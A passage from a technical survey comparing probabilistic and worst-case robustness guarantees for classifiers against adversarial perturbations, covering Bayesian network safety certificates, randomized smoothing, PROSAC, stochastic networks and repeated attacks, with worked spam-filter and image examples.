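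| Size limit | Fooled by the best single perturbation | Fooled by some perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.79 | 50% | 52% |
| 2.26 | 90% | 95% |
| 2.40 | 95% | 98% |

The last column is never smaller than the middle one. For any size limit r and any distribution of victims,

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of P(δ fools the victim) ≤ P(some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r fools the victim).

To prove this, we can take any perturbation within the limit. The victims it fools are among those that at least one perturbation within the limit can fool, so their probability cannot be larger. This holds for every such perturbation, including the best one. The two sides are equal only if one perturbation fools all the victims that can be fooled, except for a group with probability zero.

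On the left, the attacker chooses a single perturbation before knowing the classifier's parameters, whereas on the right the attacker sees the parameters first and can choose a different perturbation for each set.

An attacker who doesn't know which victim it faces can be half as likely to succeed as one who does, even with only two equally likely victims. In this example, the input is a single number, x0 = 0, with true label 1. One victim's score is 1 − x and the other's is 1 + x, and a victim errs when its score is zero or less. If the perturbation can be at most 1 in either direction, only +1 fools the first victim and only −1 fools the second. Any one perturbation therefore succeeds with probability at most 0.5, but an attacker who knows the victim succeeds with probability 1. Larger perturbations don't help the attacker who doesn't know the victim, because any perturbation that fools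 one victim raises the other's score.

The gap can be just as extreme for ordinary linear classifiers with many features. Suppose the average victim has slopes w and gives x0 a score of s, and that this score varies little between victims. Suppose also that the sampling variances of the slopes add up to ‖w‖² and are spread evenly over thousands of features. A typical victim's slope vector then has norm of about 1.41‖w‖, so its boundary is only about 0.71s/‖w‖ from x0. If the perturbation's norm is limited to 0.8s/‖w‖, an attacker who knows the victim's parameters can fool almost every victim. An attacker who doesn't know them can lower the expected score by at most 80%, and hardly any victim errs because random errors in thousands of slopes largely cancel along any fixed direction.

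### What a share of safe victims rules out

If at least a share 1 − η of the possible victims is safe against every perturbation up to size r, the right-hand side of the inequality is at most η, so no α-adversarial example with α > η exists within r. For example, if 90% of victims are safe, no perturbation up to size r can succeed with probability greater than 0.1.

An evaluator can rule out a highly reliable attack by showing that a small fraction of victims are safe. A 0.95-adversarial example has to fool at least 95% of victims, so it cannot exist if more than 5% of them are safe. An evaluator who can train victims could draw 20 at random and run a verification tool on each. If the tool certifies at least four, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that more than 5% of all possible victims are safe, because if 5% or fewer were safe, the tool would certify four or more less than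 2% of the time. Victims on which the tool runs out of time count as unsafe, which makes the test harder to pass but doesn't invalidate it.

The converse is false, because there may be no 0.95-adversarial perturbation of a given size even when 5% or fewer of the victims are safe at that size. In the two-victim example, no perturbation of any size succeeds with probability above 0.5, yet neither victim is safe at size 1. The problem is milder in the two-feature example, where more than 5% of victims remain safe only up to a size of about 2.27, while the smallest 0.95-adversarial perturbation has size 2.40. Counting safe victims can't rule out a 0.95-adversarial example between these sizes, although none exists.

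### Safety of Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define its probabilistic safety as

P_safe = P( for every x in T, the network's output at x lies in S ),

where the probability is over weights drawn from the posterior. T is a set of inputs, such as all those within a given distance of x0, and S is a set of acceptable outputs. If S contains the outputs that give the true label, then 1 − P_safe is the right-hand side of the inequality above. Wicker and colleagues include an equivalent inequality in their supplement, stated for safe outputs instead of errors.

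To compute a lower limit on P_safe, the algorithm draws a set of weights from the posterior and surrounds it with a box, so that each weight has a small range. It then propagates the ranges of the inputs and the weights through the network together. In the interval version, each product of a weight and a unit's value takes its smallest and largest values at the corners of the two ranges. If every resulting output is acceptable, all the networks in the box are safe against every allowed perturbation. The algorithm repeats this for many draws, merges overlapping boxes and adds up their posterior probability. A box that fails the check may still contain safe networks, so the total can be too low but not too high.

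One network that Wicker and colleagues tested has a single hidden layer of 512 units and advises pilots on how to avoid a collision. Of the four properties tested, two require it to recommend a descent or a climb throughout a region of inputs, and two require it never to do so.

| Property | Certified lower limit, interval bounds | Certified lower limit, linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always recommends a descent | 0.9739 | 0.9798 |
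| Always recommends a climb | 0.9701 | 0.9867 |
| Never recommends a descent | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Never recommends a climb | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

Linear bounds took about five times as long, at most 12 minutes per property. If a wrong recommendation counts as a misclassification, the first figure implies that no single input in that region fools more than 2.61% of the networks drawn from the posterior.

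On MNIST, with a network of two hidden layers of 256 units, the lower limit exceeded 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images. For these images, no single perturbation of the allowed size changes the label in more than 10% of parameter draws. But perturbations were limited to 0.001 per pixel, which is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary image file if pixels run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. Networks with one hidden layer were tested at 0.025, or about six grey levels.

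The MNIST test uses the label predicted by averaging over the posterior, so the result counts as protection against misclassification only if that prediction is correct. The result also applies only to networks drawn from the fitted posterior. Wicker and colleagues approximate the posterior with a normal distribution around one set of weights, but networks trained from different starting points can end up in separate regions of weight space, so an attacker whose possible targets include retrained networks cannot assume the same limit holds for them.

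*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) adds an upper bound on P_safe, computed from boxes of unsafe weights. A similar calculation could certify an attack. For a fixed altered input, an evaluator could add up the probability of the boxes in which every network mislabels it. The total would be a proven lower bound on that input's success probability, with no sampling error, provided the victims' weights follow the posterior.

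The 2023 paper also studies the case where the company averages the predictions of all the networks and acts on the average. The averaged classifier is a single fixed target, and the paper calls its resistance to perturbations decision robustness. It can be robust even if many of the individual networks are not, since different perturbations may fool different networks.

In one example, a network with two classes has to distinguish a photograph of a 50 km/h sign from warning signs. For every image within 2/255 of the original in each pixel, the average probability of the correct class is at least 0.81, so the averaged classifier gets all of these images right. This bound also limits the share of individual networks that an attacker can fool, because a fooled network gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. If a share q of the networks were fooled, the average could be no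 higher than 1 − q/2, so q is at most 0.38. The average is computed with a separate worst-case perturbation for each box of weights, so the 38% limit holds even if the attacker knows which network was drawn.

Wicker and colleagues also describe extensions to control systems, including one that removes unsafe weights from the posterior so that the system never uses them. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) cites *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*.

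### Certificates against random noise

Some certificates keep the classifier fixed and take the probability over noise in the input. The method in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* draws noisy copies of an input and records the smallest margin by which the correct class beats one chosen rival. With enough copies, if this margin is zero or more, the probability that the classifier confuses the two classes is at most a stated bound. For an error probability of 0.001 and a confidence of 99.999%, the formula requires about 25,000 copies. A certificate against all errors has to cover every rival class.

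The paper also searches for the largest noise level it can certify. On MNIST networks, the certified levels were up to nearly 50 times as large as those from an earlier method for random noise. The earlier method's levels were close to the worst-case ones because it starts by bounding the network's output over all possible perturbations.

Certification against large random noise does not protect a classifier from an attacker. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image the same weight w. If every pixel may change by at most r, an attacker can shift the score by 784rw. Uniform random noise within the same limits shifts it with a standard deviation of only about 16rw, because most of the changes cancel out. The attacker's shift is about 48 times this standard deviation, so a classifier could almost never fail under random noise and still be easy to attack.

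A defender can also train a network to resist random noise. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, define probabilistic robustness as the probability that a randomly perturbed input is still classified correctly. They prove a lower limit on it and use that limit as the training objective. The limit looks complicated, but most of its terms cancel, leaving Markov's inequality:

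P(noise causes an error) ≤ (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss of any misclassified input).

The loss is again minus the logarithm of the true label's probability. If another class scores at least as high as the true one, the true label's probability is at most one half and the loss is at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.035 therefore guarantees an error probability of at most about 5%.

Maximising Zhang and colleagues' limit amounts to minimising the average loss under random noise. Their training procedure draws adversarial examples but gives the most damaging ones less weight, so that the result represents ordinary noise. They report that this consistently improved probabilistic robustness. They present the lower weight as an advantage because it stops the network from concentrating on worst-case attacks, but those attacks matter most to a defender who faces an attacker.

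### Certificates over test data

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, ask what share of inputs a particular attack can turn into errors. The classifier, the type of attack and the maximum perturbation size are fixed. The randomness comes from the inputs and any random choices the attack makes. An input counts only if the classifier labels it correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. This share is an average over one column of the earlier grid of inputs and victims.

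PROSAC runs the attack on a separate set of calibration inputs and tests the hypothesis that this share exceeds a threshold. The attacker can also choose settings such as the number of steps, so the classifier has to pass at every setting. The test therefore uses the largest p-value, which comes from the setting with the weakest evidence of safety. It needs no correction for running many tests, because one failure is enough to withhold the certificate. To look for the setting with the largest p-value without trying them all, Feng and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to compute.

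In experiments with four attacks, vision transformers were generally more robust than ResNets, an older type of image classifier, and large models were more robust than small ones.

A PROSAC result covers only the attacks tested. For example, if one attack with fixed settings fools none of 29 randomly chosen images that the classifier labels correctly, a binomial test gives 95% confidence that the attack fools less than 10% of such images. A better attack might fool all of them. The result also gives no guarantee for any particular image, since all the errors may fall on the same small group of inputs. PROSAC can be applied to large models because it doesn't have to rule out every perturbation.

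### Chance constraints in the defender's training

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, put the probability constraint on the defender, who chooses the classifier's parameters while the input is random. The classifier should have a low probability of error under every input distribution close to the training data. Closeness is measured by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

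Robustness can also be measured against an attacker whose average perturbation across the whole dataset is limited. Suppose ten emails lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0 from a filter's boundary, and the attacker may move them by 0.06 on average, or 0.6 in total. Moving the three nearest emails to the boundary uses all 0.6, so the worst-case error rate is 30%. This rate would be the same if the other seven emails were farther from the boundary. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that training under this constraint is related to the conditional value-at-risk of the distance to misclassification, which averages over the inputs nearest the boundary. When a linear classifier labels an input correctly, this distance equals the certified radius.

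For linear classifiers, the problem reduces to minimising a penalised loss that stops growing once an example is badly misclassified. This loss is not convex, but standard descent methods appeared to find the global minimum in the experiments.

Worst-case robustness certificates are based on an attacker who knows the classifier, and the constraint controls how many inputs are vulnerable. It does not limit the probability that a given perturbation fools a classifier whose parameters the attacker doesn't know. A company could reduce that probability by making its trained parameters harder to predict, even if every classifier it might train had the same certified distance as before.

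### What each guarantee says about security

These guarantees fail in different ways:

| Guarantee | What is fixed | What is random | What a violation means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case certificate | The classifier, the input and the size limit | Nothing | A perturbation within the limit changes the label, so the proof or the software is wrong |
| Success probability of an α-adversarial example | The input and the perturbation | The victim's parameters | The perturbation fools less than a share α of victims, so the attacker misjudged their distribution |
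| Probabilistic safety | The input and the size limit | The network's weights | Perturbations within the limit, perhaps a different one for each network, fool more of the networks than stated |
| Noise certificate | The classifier and the input | The noise | Noise causes errors more often than stated, through an unlucky sample or a wrong noise distribution |
| PROSAC | The classifier, the attack and the size limit | The inputs and the attack's random choices | The attack fools more inputs than stated, through an unlucky or unrepresentative calibration set |
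| Ho-Nguyen and Wright's constraint | The classifier and the permitted distance from the training data | The input | The error rate is higher than stated, so the inputs differ from the training data by more than the permitted distance |

One successful perturbation is enough to refute a worst-case certificate, but a 0.95-adversarial example can fail against up to 5% of victim classifiers and still meet its definition.

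Certificates are useful because parameters don't always stay secret. An employee may leak them, or an attacker may learn enough about the decision boundary by sending the filter test emails. A certificate holds in both cases and requires no assumption about what the attacker believes. But it must be recomputed whenever the company retrains the filter, and for large networks the distance that tools can certify may be too small to matter. It can also make a classifier look less secure than it is in practice. In the example with thousands of uncertain slopes, almost every victim has an adversarial perturbation within 0.8 times s/‖w‖, but an attacker without the parameters has almost no chance of finding one that works.

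The success probability describes that attacker's position much better, but it is weak as a measure of security because it assumes a single attempt. If one of the two possible victims is fooled only by +1 and the other only by −1, an attacker who sends both altered inputs is certain to get one past the filter, although neither input alone succeeds with probability above 0.5. More attempts with different perturbations can raise the attacker's probability of success from the left-hand side of the inequality towards the right-hand side.

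A high success probability is therefore strong evidence that a classifier is insecure, while a low one is much weaker evidence that it is secure. The gap between the attacker's success rates with and without knowledge of the parameters shows how much of the defence depends on keeping them secret. In the two-feature example, an attacker limited to perturbations of size 2.40 fools 95% of victims without knowing their parameters and would fool 98% if it knew them. Secrecy protects only about three victims in a hundred, so a company with this filter would gain more from increasing the certified distance than from guarding its parameters.

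## Guarantees when the prediction or the attack is itself random

A company can randomize each prediction by adding noise to the input or drawing new weights, and an attacker can draw the perturbation at random. A success probability calculated over this randomness allows only limited conclusions about a classifier whose parameters are fixed but unknown.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier's answer with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every feature. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original (base) classifier is most likely to assign to such a copy. With two classes, if the winning class has probability p, no perturbation shorter than

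σΦ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so for p = 0.95 and σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.645, or about 0.41.

The proof shows that, of all base classifiers with winning share p, the one that loses the most votes when the input moves by a distance r is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to the move. Its winning share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below the certified radius. If the base classifier is linear, smoothing leaves its labels unchanged and the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary.

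This is a worst-case certificate, although it comes from random noise. A low error rate under noise protects the vote from an attacker, but it does not protect the base classifier, as the example with 784 pixels showed.

For a neural network, p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower confidence limit for p, then put that limit into the formula. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky noise sample. The 99.9% confidence refers to the estimate of p, not to how often attacks succeed. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.99993 and the certified radius is only about 3.8σ.

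With more than two classes, setting separate limits on the probabilities of the winner and the runner-up can give a larger radius. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) show that some earlier work divided the permitted error between only these two limits, which is not valid when the same data also determine which class is the runner-up. Dividing it among all 1,000 ImageNet classes is valid but wasteful, so they group the unlikely classes together to reduce the number of limits needed.

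Certification took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the computation by weakening the guarantee. With 2,000 noisy copies per image, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14. The paper's method certified 56%, using one copy for the certificate and 50 to choose the label. Its guarantee holds only on average over future inputs, at most 5% of which are expected to receive approval after a perturbation has changed their label. Like PROSAC's guarantee, it gives no assurance about a particular email or a different victim.

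### Adversarial examples of level P

The certificate applies to an ideal classifier that counts every possible noisy copy of the input. In practice, a smoothing defence takes a vote over n copies, with new noise each time, so the same input can receive different labels. *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) therefore defines an adversarial example of level P as an altered input for which the n-copy vote has probability at least P of differing from the ideal classifier's label for the original input.

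On the ideal classifier's boundary, each copy is equally likely to vote either way, so the attack succeeds about half the time regardless of the number of copies. With 100 votes, the share of wrong votes has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The normal quantile for 0.8 is 0.842, so to reach P = 0.8, each copy must vote wrongly with probability 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.05, or about 0.5421. This requires moving at least σΦ⁻¹(0.5421), or about 0.106σ, past the boundary. With 10,000 votes, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the extra distance is about 0.011σ.

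In general the extra distance is roughly 1.25zσ/√n, where z is now the normal quantile for P. The company makes this uncertainty small by choosing a large n, but more votes don't reduce an attacker's uncertainty about the base classifier's parameters.

Maho and colleagues attacked 200 ImageNet images with three methods that use only the predicted label, allowing up to 2,000 queries per image. The base classifier was a ResNet-50. Noise with σ = 0.05 lowered its accuracy by 3 percentage points, compared with 12 for σ = 0.15. The perturbations the attacks found were at least 30 times as large as the certified radius.

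This gap does not rule out smaller successful perturbations, because the attacks had limited information. An attacker who knew the network's weights might have found shorter ones. The certificate also has to allow for the worst base classifier with the same p, and a real network may be far from that case. Delattre and colleagues conclude that better confidence limits close only part of the gap, and they derive larger radii by also using limits on how quickly the network's output can change.

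To save queries, Maho and colleagues counted level P as reached when a fraction P of the votes was wrong, which is much stricter than their own definition. For P = 0.8 and a flat boundary, an input must move 0.84σ past the boundary, about eight times the distance their definition requires with 100 votes. They still found that raising the level to 0.8 made the perturbations only slightly larger.

They also found that using fewer votes made the attacks harder, but a large certified radius needs many votes. All three attacks use binary search to locate the boundary, and the search goes wrong when labels near the boundary change from one query to the next. This protection depends on the method of attack, since an attacker who computes the perturbation on a surrogate does not need to search the victim's boundary.

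The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the vote is too close to determine a label reliably, which happened on 12% of ordinary ImageNet images with 100 votes and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force it to abstain with a perturbation slightly inside the certified radius, because the certificate rules out only a change in the ideal label. Whether forcing an abstention counts as a successful attack depends on what the company does with emails its filter leaves unclassified.

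If the attacker does not know the base classifier's parameters, level P holds only for the parameters used to compute it. The overall success probability is the chance that a victim's vote is wrong, averaged over the possible victims. With many votes, that chance is close to 0 or 1 for most victims, so the attacker must again find an α-adversarial example, this time for smoothed classifiers.

### Networks that redraw their weights

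Some networks draw new weights or randomly switch off units (dropout) for each prediction, and average the scores from several draws. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) studies an attacker who computes a perturbation δ using one set of draws, after which the network makes its prediction using another.

For linear scores they give an exact condition, provided both sets of draws label the original correctly. For each wrong class c, let m be the true class's lead over c at the original input, according to the draws used for the prediction. Let g be the direction in which this lead falls, with length equal to the fall per unit of distance, and θ the angle between g and δ. The lead disappears after a distance of

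m / (‖g‖ cos θ)

along δ if cos θ is positive, and never disappears otherwise. The altered input keeps its correct label if and only if ‖δ‖ is less than this distance for every wrong class.

The made-up spam filters from the beginning illustrate the condition. The surrogate's step to its boundary has length 2. The first victim has a lead of 10.4, so its boundary is 10.4/4.98, or 2.09, away in the direction of that step, and the attack fails. For the second victim the distance is 9.5/5.12, or 1.86, and the attack succeeds. The condition doesn't require the weights to change between predictions, so it also applies to a surrogate and a victim trained once on different data.

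The condition does not provide a probability. Däubener and Fischer consider a general expression hard to derive because the perturbation and the predicting network both vary. But once the attacker has fixed δ, the earlier formula based on the mean and standard deviation of the score gives the exact probability if there are two classes and the weights are normally distributed.

The angle depends on how much the draws vary. Suppose there are thousands of features and the random part of each draw's gradient is as long as the average gradient. If the attack uses one draw and the prediction uses another, the cosine of the angle between their gradients is about 0.5. The prediction's gradient is 1.41 times as long as the average one, so each unit of movement lowers the lead by 0.71 times as much as the best direction does on average. This factor is the product of the cosine and the gradient's relative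 length. If the prediction averages 100 draws, the cosine rises to about 0.70 but the gradient shortens to 1.005 times the average length, so the product is still 0.71. If the attacker averages 100 draws and the prediction uses one, the product rises to 0.995.

The calculation agrees with Däubener and Fischer's analysis, in which more draws help the attacker but the number used for the prediction hardly matters. They tested both claims on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, mainly with one-step gradient attacks. Using more draws in the attack lowered accuracy for every type of network. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that networks still labelled correctly when the attack used 100 draws. Perturbations had a maximum norm of 1.5 on FashionMNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

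| Source of randomness | Dataset | One draw per prediction | 100 draws per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, Bayesian network | FashionMNIST | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| Weights, infinite mixture | FashionMNIST | 44.7 | 48.0 |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 | FashionMNIST | 36.2 | 35.9 |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | FashionMNIST | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| Dropout, 30% | CIFAR-10 | 42.6 | 42.8 |
| Dropout, 60% | CIFAR-10 | 47.2 | 47.0 |

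Within each pair, the network whose predictions varied more was harder to attack. The angles were larger, as the theory predicts, but the more variable networks also had shorter average gradients. The experiment does not separate these two possible causes. For small perturbations, the linear condition predicted accuracy well on the first 100 FashionMNIST images. A version of the condition for curved boundaries guaranteed almost nothing as the perturbations grew.

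The number of draws can matter for a single input even though it hardly affects accuracy over a whole dataset. Averaging makes success more likely for inputs already past the average boundary and less likely for those short of it, and the two effects can cancel across many images. If the victim in the two-feature example averages over 100 draws of its parameters from the attacker's distribution, the standard deviation of its score is a tenth as large. An intensity of 1.03 is then enough for a success probability of 0.95, compared with the 1.735 needed against a single unknown victim.

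An attack's success rate on a network that redraws its weights estimates α only if each prediction uses a single draw and the draws vary in the same way as separately trained victim networks. Dropout on one trained network is unlikely to meet the second condition, because every draw shares the same underlying weights.

### A random perturbation against one fixed victim

*Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the classifier fixed and randomises the attack. The attacker looks for a distribution of altered inputs, such as Gaussian noise around a shifted centre, for which the classifier mislabels a random draw with probability at least p.

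The attacker estimates this probability by sending random draws to the victim and counting how many it mislabels. The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, then gives a lower confidence limit. For example, if the victim mislabels 970 of 1,000 draws, the attacker can be 95% confident that the success probability is at least about 0.96. The limit applies to new draws from the same distribution.

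Zhang and colleagues train for probabilistic robustness, which is one minus the same probability, with the noise centred on the original input. They credit the idea to a 2018 paper by Webb and others.

Neither version covers how a different classifier would respond. Suppose the attacker in the two-feature example cannot query the victim and so computes the bound on the surrogate. The attacker uses noise centred 0.1 past the surrogate's boundary, with a standard deviation of 0.03 per feature. More than 99.9% of draws fool the surrogate, and with enough samples the attacker could certify a 99.9% success rate on it. But a random draw fools a random victim with probability of only about 0.62.

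Randomising the perturbation also cannot improve the odds of a single attempt, whether the victim is known or not, because the average success probability of the draws is never higher than that of the best one. Randomising can still help an attacker who has no idea which victim is more likely. In the example where one victim errs only at +1 and the other only at −1, choosing between +1 and −1 at random succeeds half the time against either victim.

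### Whether trying again helps

These probabilities can all be 0.8 for the first attempt and still lead to very different results after ten. If a particular victim mislabels the altered input with probability q on each attempt, and the randomness is new each time, then at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. An attacker who does not know the victim has to average this probability over the possible victims.

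| How a first attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every victim errs 80% of the time, with new noise at each attempt | 0.992 | Above 0.9999 |
| 70% of victims always err, 20% err half the time and 10% never do | 0.875 | 0.90 |
| 80% of victims always err and 20% never do | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last row describes an ordinary unknown victim with fixed parameters. Resending the same altered email produces the same answer, so the attacker can gain only by changing the email, as in the earlier example with two victims.

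In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examine how repeated attempts can defeat random defences. A classifier that labels an altered input correctly 99% of the time has only a 0.37 probability of labelling it correctly in all of 100 independent attempts. The paper compares ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. Repeated attempts steadily lowered the accuracy of ordinary smoothing, even with 100 votes per prediction, but had no effect on the fixed-noise version.

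Fixed noise has an advantage on average, but not for every input. If it produces the wrong label for an input, it does so every time. For an attacker who does not know the noise, it is one more unknown parameter of the classifier, and the chance constraint can include it. If the attacker learns the noise, the classifier is fully known. Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid having to keep the noise secret permanently by drawing new noise for each query, after the attacker has chosen the perturbation.

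Lucas and colleagues found that fixing the noise made little difference to smoothing under attacks with full access to the model, once the prediction was a vote over about five noisy copies of the input. Fixing the noise did more harm to a defence that adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. This defence's accuracy under attack was 88% with new noise and 67% with one fixed pattern, but alternating between three patterns restored the lost accuracy.

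Repeated queries can help an attacker even when they never change the label. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a defence that multiplies a network's scores by a random factor. A positive factor leaves the highest-scoring class unchanged, so resubmitting an altered image doesn't change its label. But an attacker still searching for a perturbation can average several answers to recover the scores. With averaging, an attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier random defence and 70% against two others. Random scaling resisted the attack better, although averaging more queries also improves the attacker's estimates of its scores.

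*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends first checking that an attack works with the randomness fixed, then gradually restoring it. To estimate α, an evaluator also has to vary the victim. If one smoothed filter mislabels the same email 59 times out of 59, those successes come from only one victim, so they cannot replace the earlier test on 59 fresh victims.
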